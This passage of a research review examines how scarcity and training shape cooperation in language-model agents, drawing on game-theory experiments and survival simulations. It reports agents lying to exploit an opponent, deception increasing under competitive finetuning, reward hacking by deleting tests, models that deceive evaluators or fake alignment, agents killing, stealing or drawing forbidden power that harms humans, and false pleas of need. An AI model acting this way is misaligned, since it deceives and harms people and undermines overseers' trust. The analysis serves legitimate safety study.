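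If both players ask for all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other. If the player with the losing hand asks for none, the other gets all ten, worth 100. Since each player has the winning hand about half the time, each averages 27.5 per round when both are greedy and 50 when they cooperate. But in any single round, each player does best by asking for all ten.

Piche and colleagues trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with standard reinforcement learning, and all of them ended up at the greedy payoff in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model started more cooperative and gradually became greedy. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly scored above the greedy payoff before falling to it, while Llama and Gemma started with low scores and moved directly to greedy play. The shift from cooperation to opportunism is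 therefore clearest in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins. But when Piche and colleagues trained an agent against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, it learned to lie. After about 50 training steps, the agent started to exploit its opponent. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and the larger model accepted this.

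### How Advantage Alignment changes the update

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy according to each move's advantage, or how much better the move turned out than a baseline. To estimate it, Piche and colleagues play several games from the same random starting conditions. If an agent earns 12 points from some round onwards in one game, and 9, 8 and 4 in the others, its advantage in the first game is 12 minus the average of the others, 7, which gives 5. Standard training makes moves with positive advantages more likely and moves with negative ones less likely.

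Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque and colleagues developed for small networks, also counts the partner's advantage. Piche and colleagues adapted it to language models. In round *t*, it replaces the agent's own advantage *A*1(*t*) with

*A*1(*t*) + β × γ × *A*2(*t*) × Σ γ^(*t* − *k*) × *A*1(*k*).

Here *A*2 is the partner's advantage, and the sum runs over all earlier rounds *k*. The factor γ gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum is positive if the agent has been doing well and negative if it has been doing badly.

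If β is 1, γ is 0.9 and there has been one earlier round, grabbing now gives the agent an advantage of +1 and its partner −2. Sharing gives the agent −1 and its partner +2.

| Agent's advantage in the earlier round | Move now | Standard weight | Weight with Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Grab | +1 | −2.24 |
| +2 | Share | −1 | +2.24 |
| −2 | Grab | +1 | +4.24 |
| −2 | Share | −1 | −4.24 |

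Standard training reinforces grabbing after both good and bad rounds. Advantage Alignment reinforces sharing after a good round and grabbing after a bad one, which resembles tit-for-tat. Its derivation assumes that the partner tends to choose actions that bring it high rewards. Sharing after a good round rewards the partner's earlier good behaviour, which gives the partner a reason to repeat it.

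The table compares agents by their average reward per round in Trust-and-Split.

| How the agent was trained | Against itself | Against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| On both players' total reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| With Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the total reward are the best partners but also the easiest to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lose some of the gains from cooperation but are much harder to exploit. They earned more than the fully cooperative agents when the two were matched, 44.9 to 37.1. When a new agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate because that earned it the most.

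The average of 41.6 also includes two training runs, out of eight, that ended in greedy play. If those two earned about 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. The method worked only on Qwen 2.5. When Piche and colleagues tried it on Olmo 3 with the same settings, all three runs broke down into malformed text. The method also needs access to both agents' rewards during training, which competing companies would be unlikely to share.

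### Is it the learning rule or the amount?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Qwen agents earned 2.96 points per round with the extra term and 1.0 without it. The payoffs and the rest of the training stayed the same, so the learning rule can determine the outcome when the amount of the resource is fixed. Piche and colleagues never varied that amount, so it is harder to tell whether the learning rule matters more.

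Judging by the rules of Trust-and-Split, the effect of adding coins seems to depend on whether the cap on requests rises too. If there are 20 coins and players can request up to 20, every payoff doubles and greed remains the best reply. If requests are still capped at 10, both players can get everything they ask for, and the dilemma disappears whatever the learning rule. Gathering resembled the second case, since agents stopped attacking once there were more apples than one of them could pick.

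Cooperation does not always need a special learning rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train agents on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy, without being told which. The agents learned to cooperate, but when they played only other learners, or knew whom they were facing, they learned to defect.

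Weis and colleagues explain the result in steps. An agent that meets many kinds of partners has to work out during the game how to respond to each. This adaptation makes it exploitable, because other agents learn to steer it. When two such agents meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Weis and colleagues tested each step separately, which makes the explanation more convincing, but their agents were small networks with no pretraining on human text. Piche and colleagues also had agents play earlier versions of themselves, but this alone did not prevent greed, perhaps because old copies of one agent are too similar to one another.

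Even the choice between standard algorithms can affect the outcome. *SocialJax* did not reproduce the late recovery that Perolat and colleagues saw in their commons game, and *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) suggests a possible reason. Agents trained with proximal policy optimisation, which *SocialJax* used for most of its results, kept stripping the map however long they trained. Agents that learn from stored past experience, as Perolat and colleagues' did, behaved differently in the long run.

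Changing the rules of the game can have the same effect as changing the learning rule. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that six recent models consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning. They then let the models agree on contracts or hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone could see. For example, suppose a Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim 0. If a contract makes the lone defector pay its victim 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the victim with 2. Each player then earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

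Of the four arrangements tested, contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which higher-earning models become more common. This selection raised cooperation further, so pressure to maximise one's own payoff favours defection only when defection yields the higher payoff.

### Trained models facing higher costs

If training and scarcity interact, models trained differently should respond differently when cooperating means giving up more. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this in seven families of open models. It compared each family's pretrained model with a version finetuned on example answers and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds and could see up to 40 past rounds.

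In the public goods game, when a player's return on each unit contributed to the pot fell from 0.8 to 0.4, cooperation barely changed among the pretrained models, from 59.8% to 57.2%, but fell from 42.2% to 31.4% among the most heavily trained versions. In a game where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, raising the volunteer's cost from an eighth to seven eighths of the benefit lowered cooperation from 80.6% to 70.2% in the pretrained models and from 46.0% to 33.8% in the most heavily trained ones.

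This might suggest that training makes models more sensitive to scarcity, but pretrained models may just be bad at the games. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated about 54% of the time at both the lowest and the highest return, which is close to chance. The training also had nothing to do with scarcity, since the payoffs varied only during testing.

*Coopshift* also complicates Li and Shirado's suggestion that models' generosity comes from human feedback. The versions trained on preferences or rewards cooperated 8.6 percentage points more than the versions finetuned on examples in one-shot public goods games, but slightly less over 200 rounds. A tendency to give generous answers may not last when partners sometimes defect.

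Cooperation that a model learns in one setting can carry over to a harsher one. *You Only Align Once* (2026) finetuned Qwen3-14B to cooperate in one game and then placed 100 copies in Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents compete for resources and trade. When prompted to exploit others, 85% of the finetuned copies survived, compared with 13% of unmodified copies, and 91.5% of their trades succeeded, compared with 21.6%. The training taught cooperation directly and without any shortage, so the experiment shows that a trained habit can survive scarcity at run time, but not what habits scarcity during training would produce.

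### Competing for customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, in contests where one competitor's gain is another's loss. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates or social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, each played by GPT-4o mini with a different life story, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then finetuned the model on the winning message and the reasoning that led to it. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

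They measured success by how often the trained model beat its untrained version, so 50% means no gain. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading content. These are the results for the second method:

| Contest | Model | Win rate after training | Deceptive messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
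| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

In five of the six cases, deception increased along with success, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Real people, like the simulated buyers, preferred the trained Llama model's sales texts, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

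There were exceptions. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, and Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but hardly sold better. With the first training method, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to about 15 in 1,024, while its win rate rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Some of the deception may therefore be a side effect of livelier writing rather than something the audience rewarded.

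El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by facts such as age, education and income. Misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric still increased, by an average of 18% and 19% relative to the untrained models. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The audiences could not look up a false claim, whereas real customers can complain or return a product.

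A more basic limitation is that El and Zou did not train a comparison group without competition. A model trained to please one customer, with no rivals, might exaggerate just as much. To isolate the effect of scarcity, an experiment would have to vary how many messages can win while keeping the audience the same.

### Paying for every token

Long reasoning takes a lot of compute, so developers often train models to keep it short. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes several ways to do this. A length penalty lowers the reward as an answer gets longer, and a budget sets a target length, which may shrink during training. Some methods penalise length more on easy problems than on hard ones.

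A naive penalty can reward the wrong thing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and both lose 0.6 for every 1,000 tokens. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HMPO*, propose a rule that puts correctness first. It sets a budget *b* equal to the median length of the model's correct attempts at the same problem. A correct answer of *n* tokens, with *n* below *b*, earns

min(1, cos(π*n*/2*b*) + 0.8),

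and every other answer earns 0. The table applies both rules to six attempts at one problem. The median length of the five correct ones is 2,000 tokens.

| Attempt | Naive reward | Correctness-first reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Correct, 1,900 tokens | −0.14 | 0.88 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | −0.20 | 0 |
| Correct, 2,600 tokens | −0.56 | 0 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | −0.80 | 0 |
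| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.06 | 0 |

Under the naive rule, the short wrong answer scores higher than four of the five correct ones and above the group's average of −0.23, so training makes hasty guessing more likely. Under the other rule, it scores below the average. But a correct answer of median length or longer scores no higher than a wrong one, and the budget tightens automatically as the model learns to write less.

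On Qwen3.5-9B, this rule cut the number of tokens by 46% and left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 82.80% instead of 82.82%. Harsher limits reduced accuracy more. An older method, ThinkPrune, cut 64% of the tokens and lost seven percentage points of accuracy. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), a budget of 512 tokens roughly halved reasoning length, but accuracy on one test was 52.9%, compared with 61.7% without a penalty.

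Nobody seems to have measured how such training changes the way models treat others. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) lists measures of accuracy, token counts, speed and redundancy, mostly on mathematics and programming problems. One method's developers also used WildJailbreak, a set of prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, but it tests obedience to harmful requests rather than cooperation.

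Training a model to be brief might make it more cooperative, since GPT-4o cooperated less when it had to reason for longer. It might also make the model easier to exploit. GPT-OSS-120B, running at low reasoning effort, accepted its partner's false claim that scissors beat rock. Its reasoning covered arithmetic but not whether the partner was lying. Piche and colleagues did not repeat the game at high effort, so it is uncertain whether low effort was the cause.

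A length penalty also differs from scarcity between agents. Under Zheng and colleagues' rule, at most half of the correct attempts can receive any reward, so in that sense they compete. But they all come from the same network, and a short answer takes nothing from another agent. A penalty could encourage exploitation if the model could save tokens by leaving work to other agents, but mathematics problems do not allow this.

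### Cheating a grader

A coding agent whose program fails a test can fix the program or delete the test. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the gap between a simple score and the more complicated goal it stands for.

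Cheating a grader is different from exploiting another agent. A model that deletes a test leaves the developer with broken code but takes no reward from a rival. Unlike a partner in a repeated game, the grader also can't retaliate in the next round. *Moloch's Bargain* combines the two, since the messages mislead the same audience that grades them.

Training can still push a model towards cheating when honest attempts rarely earn reward. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, nine honest and one that deletes the test, and each attempt earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If the task is easy and all ten pass, they earn the same reward, so training favours none of them. If the task is too hard and only the cheating attempt passes, the average reward is 0.1. The cheating attempt then scores 0.9 above average and each honest one 0.1 below, so training strongly reinforces cheating.

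Cheating may be rare to begin with. In Jiang and colleagues' study, Qwen3-8B took shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts when given a neutral prompt and tests it could not edit. At that rate, about one in twelve groups of ten attempts would contain a shortcut, which is enough for training to find it if it works. When the researchers trained the model with prompts that invited cheating, 82% to 91% of its passing solutions were cheats. A strong penalty, based on a detector that reads the model's internal states, reduced this to 1% to 5%.

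Tasks with no honest solution are the extreme case. Jiang and colleagues mention ImpossibleBench, a benchmark in which the tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by ignoring them. The benchmark shows how readily a model cheats when honest work cannot pass, but not whether training on such tasks makes the model cheat elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues report in their survey that learned cheating can spread to other behaviour. They describe models that begin with harmless-looking shortcuts and go on to deceive their evaluators, hide their intentions or only pretend to share their developers' aims, sometimes even after further safety training. They attribute this to the model learning a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator instead of doing the task. El and Zou cite a related result by Betley and colleagues, who finetuned models on narrow sets of unsafe examples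 and found harmful and deceptive behaviour well outside the domain of those examples.

If the survey's explanation is right, cheating should carry over most easily to settings where the model must satisfy another evaluator. A partner in a sharing game is not an evaluator, so a model that has learned to delete tests would not necessarily take more than its share of the coins. Testing a model in Trust-and-Split before and after it learns to cheat would show whether the two behaviours are connected.

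## Simulated societies where language models must gather resources to survive

Much of the research on scarcity and language models involves no training. Researchers take an already trained model, describe a world in which agents need energy to stay alive, and ask the model what one of the agents does next. The simulation then updates the world and generates a new description for the next turn. Several of these studies report killing, theft or harm to humans, but determining how much of this behavior is caused by scarcity takes some care.

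### Two agents and no food

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* has agents search a grid for food in a version of Sugarscape. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with versions dated from October 2024 to May 2025, control the agents. An agent loses 1 unit of energy per step when it stays still and 2 when it moves, while a food source supplies 50. Agents can also send messages, give energy away, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The prompt includes these rules but no instruction to survive.

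In runs of 1,000 steps with regrowing food and room for 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared often and occasionally attacked, while GPT-4.1-mini agents tried to reproduce and rarely shared. In a much smaller test of extreme scarcity, two copies of a model started side by side with 20 units each in a world without food. A second version added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared.

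| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83 | 0 | 100 |

Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, so there were probably six trials per model and prompt. Five attacks in six trials are consistent with a true rate from about 36% to nearly 100%, and zero attacks in six are consistent with a true rate as high as 46%. GPT-4o probably attacks more than the models that never did, but the difference between 50% and 0% could easily be due to chance.

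The paper's table doesn't support its claim that aggression is linked to model size. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, while Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The experiment also has no matching trials in which two agents start with plenty of food. The longer runs had more food, but they also had more agents, more space and the option to reproduce. So although GPT-4o will often kill in a famine, it is unclear how much the famine contributes.

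The two agents also could not raise their total payoff by cooperating. An agent that stays still lives for about 20 steps on 20 units. Killing the other agent adds about 20 steps to the killer's life, while a gift lengthens the recipient's life by as much as it shortens the giver's. Some pairs searched for food together until both died, which was the most cooperative thing they could do, though there was no food to find.

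Another test in the same paper casts doubt on a general survival instinct. Agents were told to fetch treasure by crossing a poisonous area that, according to the prompt, would soon kill them. Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed in every trial, although it had killed to stay alive in half of the famine trials. Claude 3.5 Haiku had given its energy away in most of the famine trials, but it obeyed in only a third of the treasure trials. If a single drive for self-preservation explained the behavior in both tests, the models that killed for energy should also have avoided the poison.

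### Breaking a rule without needing to

DECIDE-SIM, the simulation in *Survival at Any Cost?*, does vary the supply. It has four agents, all copies of the same model, and each needs 12.5 units of power to last 13 turns. An agent can draw up to 5 units per turn from a shared battery, transfer power to another agent, move between rooms, talk, invite others to meet, or wait. It can also take 10 units at a time from a power grid, with no limit on how often. The prompt forbids this because the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and it describes taking the power as direct harm to humans.

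Each agent starts with 30, 15 or 10 units, and the battery holds as much as one agent. Unlike a fish stock, the battery never replenishes, so restraint doesn't produce a larger supply later. The study ran eleven models from 2024 and 2025 ten times at each level. The table shows the average number of forbidden draws per run, out of at most 52 agent-turns, and the percentage of agents that survived at the lowest level.

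| Model | Start with 30 | Start with 15 | Start with 10 | Survived, start with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 97.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 67.5 |
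| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45 |

Five of the eleven models changed significantly with the supply: the first four in the table and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, whose violations rose from none to about one per run. The share of turns in which Qwen 2.5 72B broke the rule rose from 38% to 60%. Differences between models were much larger than the effect of scarcity on any one of them.

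Need does not explain the increase very well. An agent that starts with either 30 or 15 units can survive without taking anything. Qwen's violations rose by 7.9 when the starting amount fell from 30 to 15, and by only 3.7 more when its survival was in doubt. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two increases were 9.6 and 1.7. These models seem to respond to a smaller number in the prompt, whether or not it threatens their survival. A crisis warning that appears when an agent has less than 5 units may add to this, because an agent that starts with 15 and takes nothing sees it near the end even though it will survive.

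The amounts support the same conclusion. At the lowest level, the four agents were short by a total of 10 units, exactly what the battery held, but the Qwen agents drew about 313 units from the grid.

The models that obeyed the rule did not share well either. Claude 3.5 Haiku agents emptied the battery, but fewer than half of them survived. If two of the four agents draw 5 units each, they survive but leave nothing for the other two, whereas 2.5 units each would save all four. Evidently, a model can refuse to harm outsiders and still not leave enough for its own group.

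Agents made almost no transfers of power at any level. In the scarcest setting, eight of the eleven models never made one, and the highest average was GPT-4o-mini's, at 1.6 per run. The design discourages giving, though. Both agents must first walk to the same table, which uses turns, and the prompt includes a warning that talking wastes precious power. Agents also don't need gifts at the two higher levels.

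Changing the prompt text had a larger effect than changing the supply. In one version, after an agent used the grid, its next prompt included a message that it felt strong guilt and an urge to put things right. Cooperative acts were followed by a similar message of satisfaction. With these messages, Qwen's violations at the lowest supply level fell from 31.3 to 6.9, a drop of 24.4, compared with the 11.6 violations that scarcity had added.

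*Survival Games* (2025) also found that behavior depended strongly on the model and the prompt. In its simulation, a robot run by a language model shares a world with two humans, and all three need food. DeepSeek models often hoarded food, while OpenAI models showed more restraint. Prompts written to defeat a model's safety training led to many more unethical acts, even from the restrained models, and cooperative prompts led to fewer.

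### Does moderate pressure produce the most trade?

An agent that takes more under scarcity may also have more reason to deal with others. Pasichnyk (2026) reports in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* that cooperation is highest under moderate pressure. The title refers to the psychological finding that performance tends to peak at a medium level of stress. In the paper's simulation, the Survival Arena, 16 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, live on a nine-by-nine grid. Each turn, an agent can gather food or tokens, move, attack, trade, rest or train one of its abilities. It then consumes food as upkeep and dies if it has none left.

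Pasichnyk varied the upkeep from 2 to 7 and kept the food supply constant. Most levels had only one game, but upkeep 2 had two and upkeep 3 had none because of a configuration error. Games lasted up to 60 turns. The original analysis uses total trades, which rose from 11 or 12 at upkeep 2 to 29 at upkeep 5 and fell to 8 at upkeep 7. But the game at upkeep 7 ended after 20 turns because nearly everyone had died, which left less time to trade. The number of trades per turn follows a different pattern.

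| Upkeep | Trades | Turns | Trades per turn | Attacks per turn | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first game) | 11 | 60 | 0.18 | 1.27 | 3 |
| 2 (second game) | 12 | 60 | 0.20 | 1.42 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 60 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 2 |
| 5 | 29 | 60 | 0.48 | 1.02 | 2 |
| 6 | 16 | 58 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 7 | 8 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 1 |

From upkeep 5 to upkeep 7, total trades fell by 72% but trades per turn fell by only 17%, so most of the decline came from shorter games. Game length doesn't explain the dip at upkeep 6, where the game lasted almost the full 60 turns. With only one game at each of these levels, both the dip and the peak could be noise. The two games at upkeep 2 had similar results, but they don't show how much games vary at higher upkeep.

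Even trades per turn understate how much the starving agents traded, because fewer of them were alive to act. Agents took 201 actions at upkeep 7, the highest pressure, compared with 648 at upkeep 2, the lowest. They completed 4.0 trades per 100 actions at upkeep 7 and 1.7 at upkeep 2. They also spent the largest share of their actions trying to trade at upkeep 7, at 9.5%.

Food is scarce even in the mildest setting. Eight food sites each regrow 3 units per turn, for a total of 24, but 16 agents with an upkeep of 2 need 32. At most 12 agents can survive indefinitely at that upkeep, 6 at an upkeep of 4, and 3 at an upkeep of 7. Because none of these games had enough food to sustain all 16 agents, they don't show how the agents behave when there is enough for everyone.

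An earlier series of games raised the upkeep as high as 15. At that level, the agents made no trades and mostly moved around, but the game lasted only five turns. At the rates in the table, one or two trades would be normal in that time, so the lack of trades is weak evidence that social behaviour collapsed. The earlier games also varied the number of food sites along with the upkeep.

Trade is an imperfect measure of cooperation because both sides can benefit without sacrificing anything. Attacks are easier to interpret, and they did not become more frequent as food ran short. This may be partly because an attack uses up a token and only injures the victim, whereas a killer in the Sugarscape world takes the victim's energy.

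Agents' options besides gathering and fighting may matter more than the upkeep. Pasichnyk ran one more game at upkeep 2 in which some agents could propose reproduction and others could accept or refuse. No agent attacked in 40 turns, compared with 76 and 85 attacks in the two 60-turn games at the same upkeep. But this game also had a smaller grid and let agents send messages, so we can't tell which change stopped the fighting.

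### When thinking uses up energy

In *The Energy Society*, published in 2026, agents spend energy by thinking. The simulation charges each agent

energy = 0.015 × tokens written × √(model size in billions of parameters).

A model with 4 billion parameters uses 120 units of energy to write 4,000 tokens, and one with 9 billion uses 180. Agents gain 200, 500 or 800 units by answering exam questions of increasing difficulty, and those that solve the same question split the reward. They can also donate energy or do nothing. An agent with no energy stops acting until another donates to it. Five small open models from 2025 and 2026 interacted for 30 rounds, in five runs per condition. Each agent was prompted to maximise its own energy in one condition and the group's total in the other.

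The main test of scarcity cut the number of questions per round from 12 to 6, with mixed effects. Under the selfish goal, where agents pursued their own energy, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 rounds with either number of questions. Qwen3-8B ran out of energy after 9 rounds instead of 14, while Qwen3.5-9B lasted slightly longer, 7 rounds instead of 5. Under the group goal, two of the small models earned more per unit of energy spent. The paper suggests that a shorter list of questions may have reduced the energy agents used to decide. Agents also got in each other's way more. Under the selfish goal, several agents chose the same question 17.2 times per run, up from 12.8.

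Halving the number of questions reduced the most that the five agents could earn in a round by only about a quarter, from 3,700 to 2,800 units, assuming they all chose different questions and answered correctly. Each agent can attempt only one question per round, so the remaining six were still enough for everyone, and only the well-paid questions became scarce.

A different variation is more informative about scarcity, although the study introduced it to examine model size. Removing the size term from the formula meant that each token used half as much energy for the smallest models and a third as much for the largest. No agent ran out of energy, and no agent donated, even under the group goal. At the normal rate of energy use, donations made up 29% of Gemma 4 E4B's actions under the group goal, and most went to models that had shut down. Greater need therefore led to more giving, as in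 some of the evolutionary models, but only when the prompt asked agents to care about the group's total. Agents told to maximise their own energy donated nothing at either rate.

The gifts were generous but not very useful. Nearly all of them went to the two largest models, which recovered only 0.45 and 0.36 units for each unit they used, so 100 units given to Qwen3.5-9B would bring the group about 36. Some donors ran out of energy themselves. If cooperation means raising the group's total, many of these donations were not cooperative.

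In a separate version with the full 12 questions, an agent could spend 10 units to make one question worthless to everyone. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times across all the runs and always under the selfish goal. The rarity of sabotage is weak evidence of restraint, because sabotage used up the agent's turn and its rivals had many other questions to choose from. The study never offered sabotage when there were only six questions. Agents also showed subtler self-interest in the advice they gave each other before choosing. Under the selfish goal, they more often recommended the same question to several others, who would then have to split the reward.

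### Five towns with the same supply

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) does not show that need drove its AI agents to crime, although the title of a September 2026 Live Science report on the experiment, *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, suggests that it did. The experiment placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. Agents lost energy over time and died if they ran out. They had more than 120 tools for actions such as moving, talking, voting, writing, managing resources, punching, stealing and arson. The town rules prohibited violence, theft, arson, deception and hoarding.

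Four of the towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth ran on a mixture. All five had the same starting resources and rules. The crime counts below come from *Emergence World*, a shorter report by Emergence AI, the company that built the towns. The last column shows how often agents begged for credits by claiming to have none when, according to the records, they had some.

| Town | Crimes | Survivors | False pleas of need |
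|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about 4 days | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within 7 days | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 7 |

Only the models differed between towns, so the experiment cannot show whether scarcity increases crime. The results also don't suggest that crime was a way to survive. Nobody died in the town with the most crime, and everyone died in the GPT-5-mini town, where agents neglected the actions that would have kept them alive. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), which rebuilt the town from its published records, reports that the original deaths appear to have come from lack of energy rather than violence, and that crime gained the criminal nothing of value. One agent did vote for its own removal, but after its relationships and the town's government broke down.

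The false pleas are the clearest case of exploitation that scarcity makes possible. Sharing by need, as in the Maasai herders' *osotua*, depends on honest claims, and an agent that pretends to be destitute takes advantage of others' willingness to help. The Claude town had no crime but the most false pleas. Its ten agents all survived the full 15 days, so the rate was 0.12 pleas per agent-day over 150 agent-days. The Grok agents lived for at most about 40 agent-days in total, so their rate was at least 0.10. As with the trades in the Survival Arena, much of the difference in total pleas comes from how long the agents survived.

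Results from the mixed town suggest that an agent's behaviour also depends on which other agents it lives with. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions when they lived only with each other and 0.4% in the mixed town. For Claude agents, the share rose from zero to 0.04%. Akkil and colleagues call this change normative drift. It might reflect a shared norm, but there were only a few agents of each model, and the figures come from one run per town. The researchers ran each town several times and saw the same general outcome, but they did not publish how much the results varied. The paper's breakdown of crimes in the mixed town also adds up to 237 rather than 352. The researchers used the makers' cheaper models rather than their strongest ones.

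### Survival stories and lists of options

The attacks may be examples of what Anagnou and Salge call an emulated stake, in which the model reproduces the kind of survival story it learned from human writing. One attacker sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

The "game" sentence reduced GPT-4o's attacks from five in six to one in six without changing the energy, the rules or the consequences. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* argues that GPT-4o attacked less when it believed it was playing, so its usual attacks may reflect a real survival instinct. It seems at least as likely that the sentence changed what kind of story the model was continuing. In preliminary tests, replacing "attack and kill" with milder wording made little difference, so the models do not react to every change of phrase. With so few trials,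 the effect of the "game" sentence could also be partly chance.

An agent that controls real equipment can do damage even if it is imitating a character. The storytelling explanation also makes the results harder to apply elsewhere, because a shortage of computing time in an office may not resemble any survival story.

The prompts also present harmful acts as options. The Sugarscape prompt tells agents that they can kill others to get their energy, whereas the agents in Gathering had to discover attacking by trial and error. The DECIDE-SIM prompt makes survival the agent's primary goal and then lists the forbidden grid under the heading "Allowed Actions". Some models may have taken this as permission. The same lists mention sharing, and models with identical prompts behaved very differently, so the options do not determine the choice. But because the prompts suggest harmful acts, the absolute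 rates of those acts are a poor guide to what agents would do without the suggestion.

Agents in the Sugarscape world can reproduce, and they die when they run out of energy. In runs with a single model, these births and deaths don't change the policy, because all agents have the same weights. Agents do adjust to their recent past. In *The Energy Society*, they chose far more of the difficult, risky questions when the simulation removed their memory of earlier rounds. That adjustment is lost when the run ends. Under training, a model that attacks at the first sign of famine might learn that attacks provoke revenge, or that they benefit the attacker.

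The evidence on newer models is thin and hard to combine. The Sugarscape and DECIDE-SIM results come from models that developers have since replaced, and the Survival Arena used an old model even though its results date from March 2026. *The Energy Society* and the simulated towns include newer models, but their worlds also differ from the earlier ones, so they do not show whether the earlier results still hold. Hyland-Wood and colleagues came closest to replicating the violent Grok town, but they used a newer Grok model and changed some of the rules. Three runs of their basic version with identical settings produced between 0 and 33 crimes, so a single run per condition provides very little evidence.

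### Comparison with people under scarcity

*Survival at Any Cost?* introduces its experiment with the claim that scarcity often makes people selfish and unethical. The human evidence is less one-sided.

Civai, Elbaek and Capraro suggest that the outcome depends on what restores the missing resource, which fits some of the simulations. In the Sugarscape famine, killing was the only way to gain energy, and some models killed. In DECIDE-SIM, the grid quickly restored power, and four models used it heavily. In *The Energy Society*, a donation could bring an agent back, and agents with a group goal donated when others shut down. The idea does not explain why agents with 15 units, who lacked nothing, broke the rule more often than agents with 30, or why agents committed hundreds of crimes that brought them no energy.

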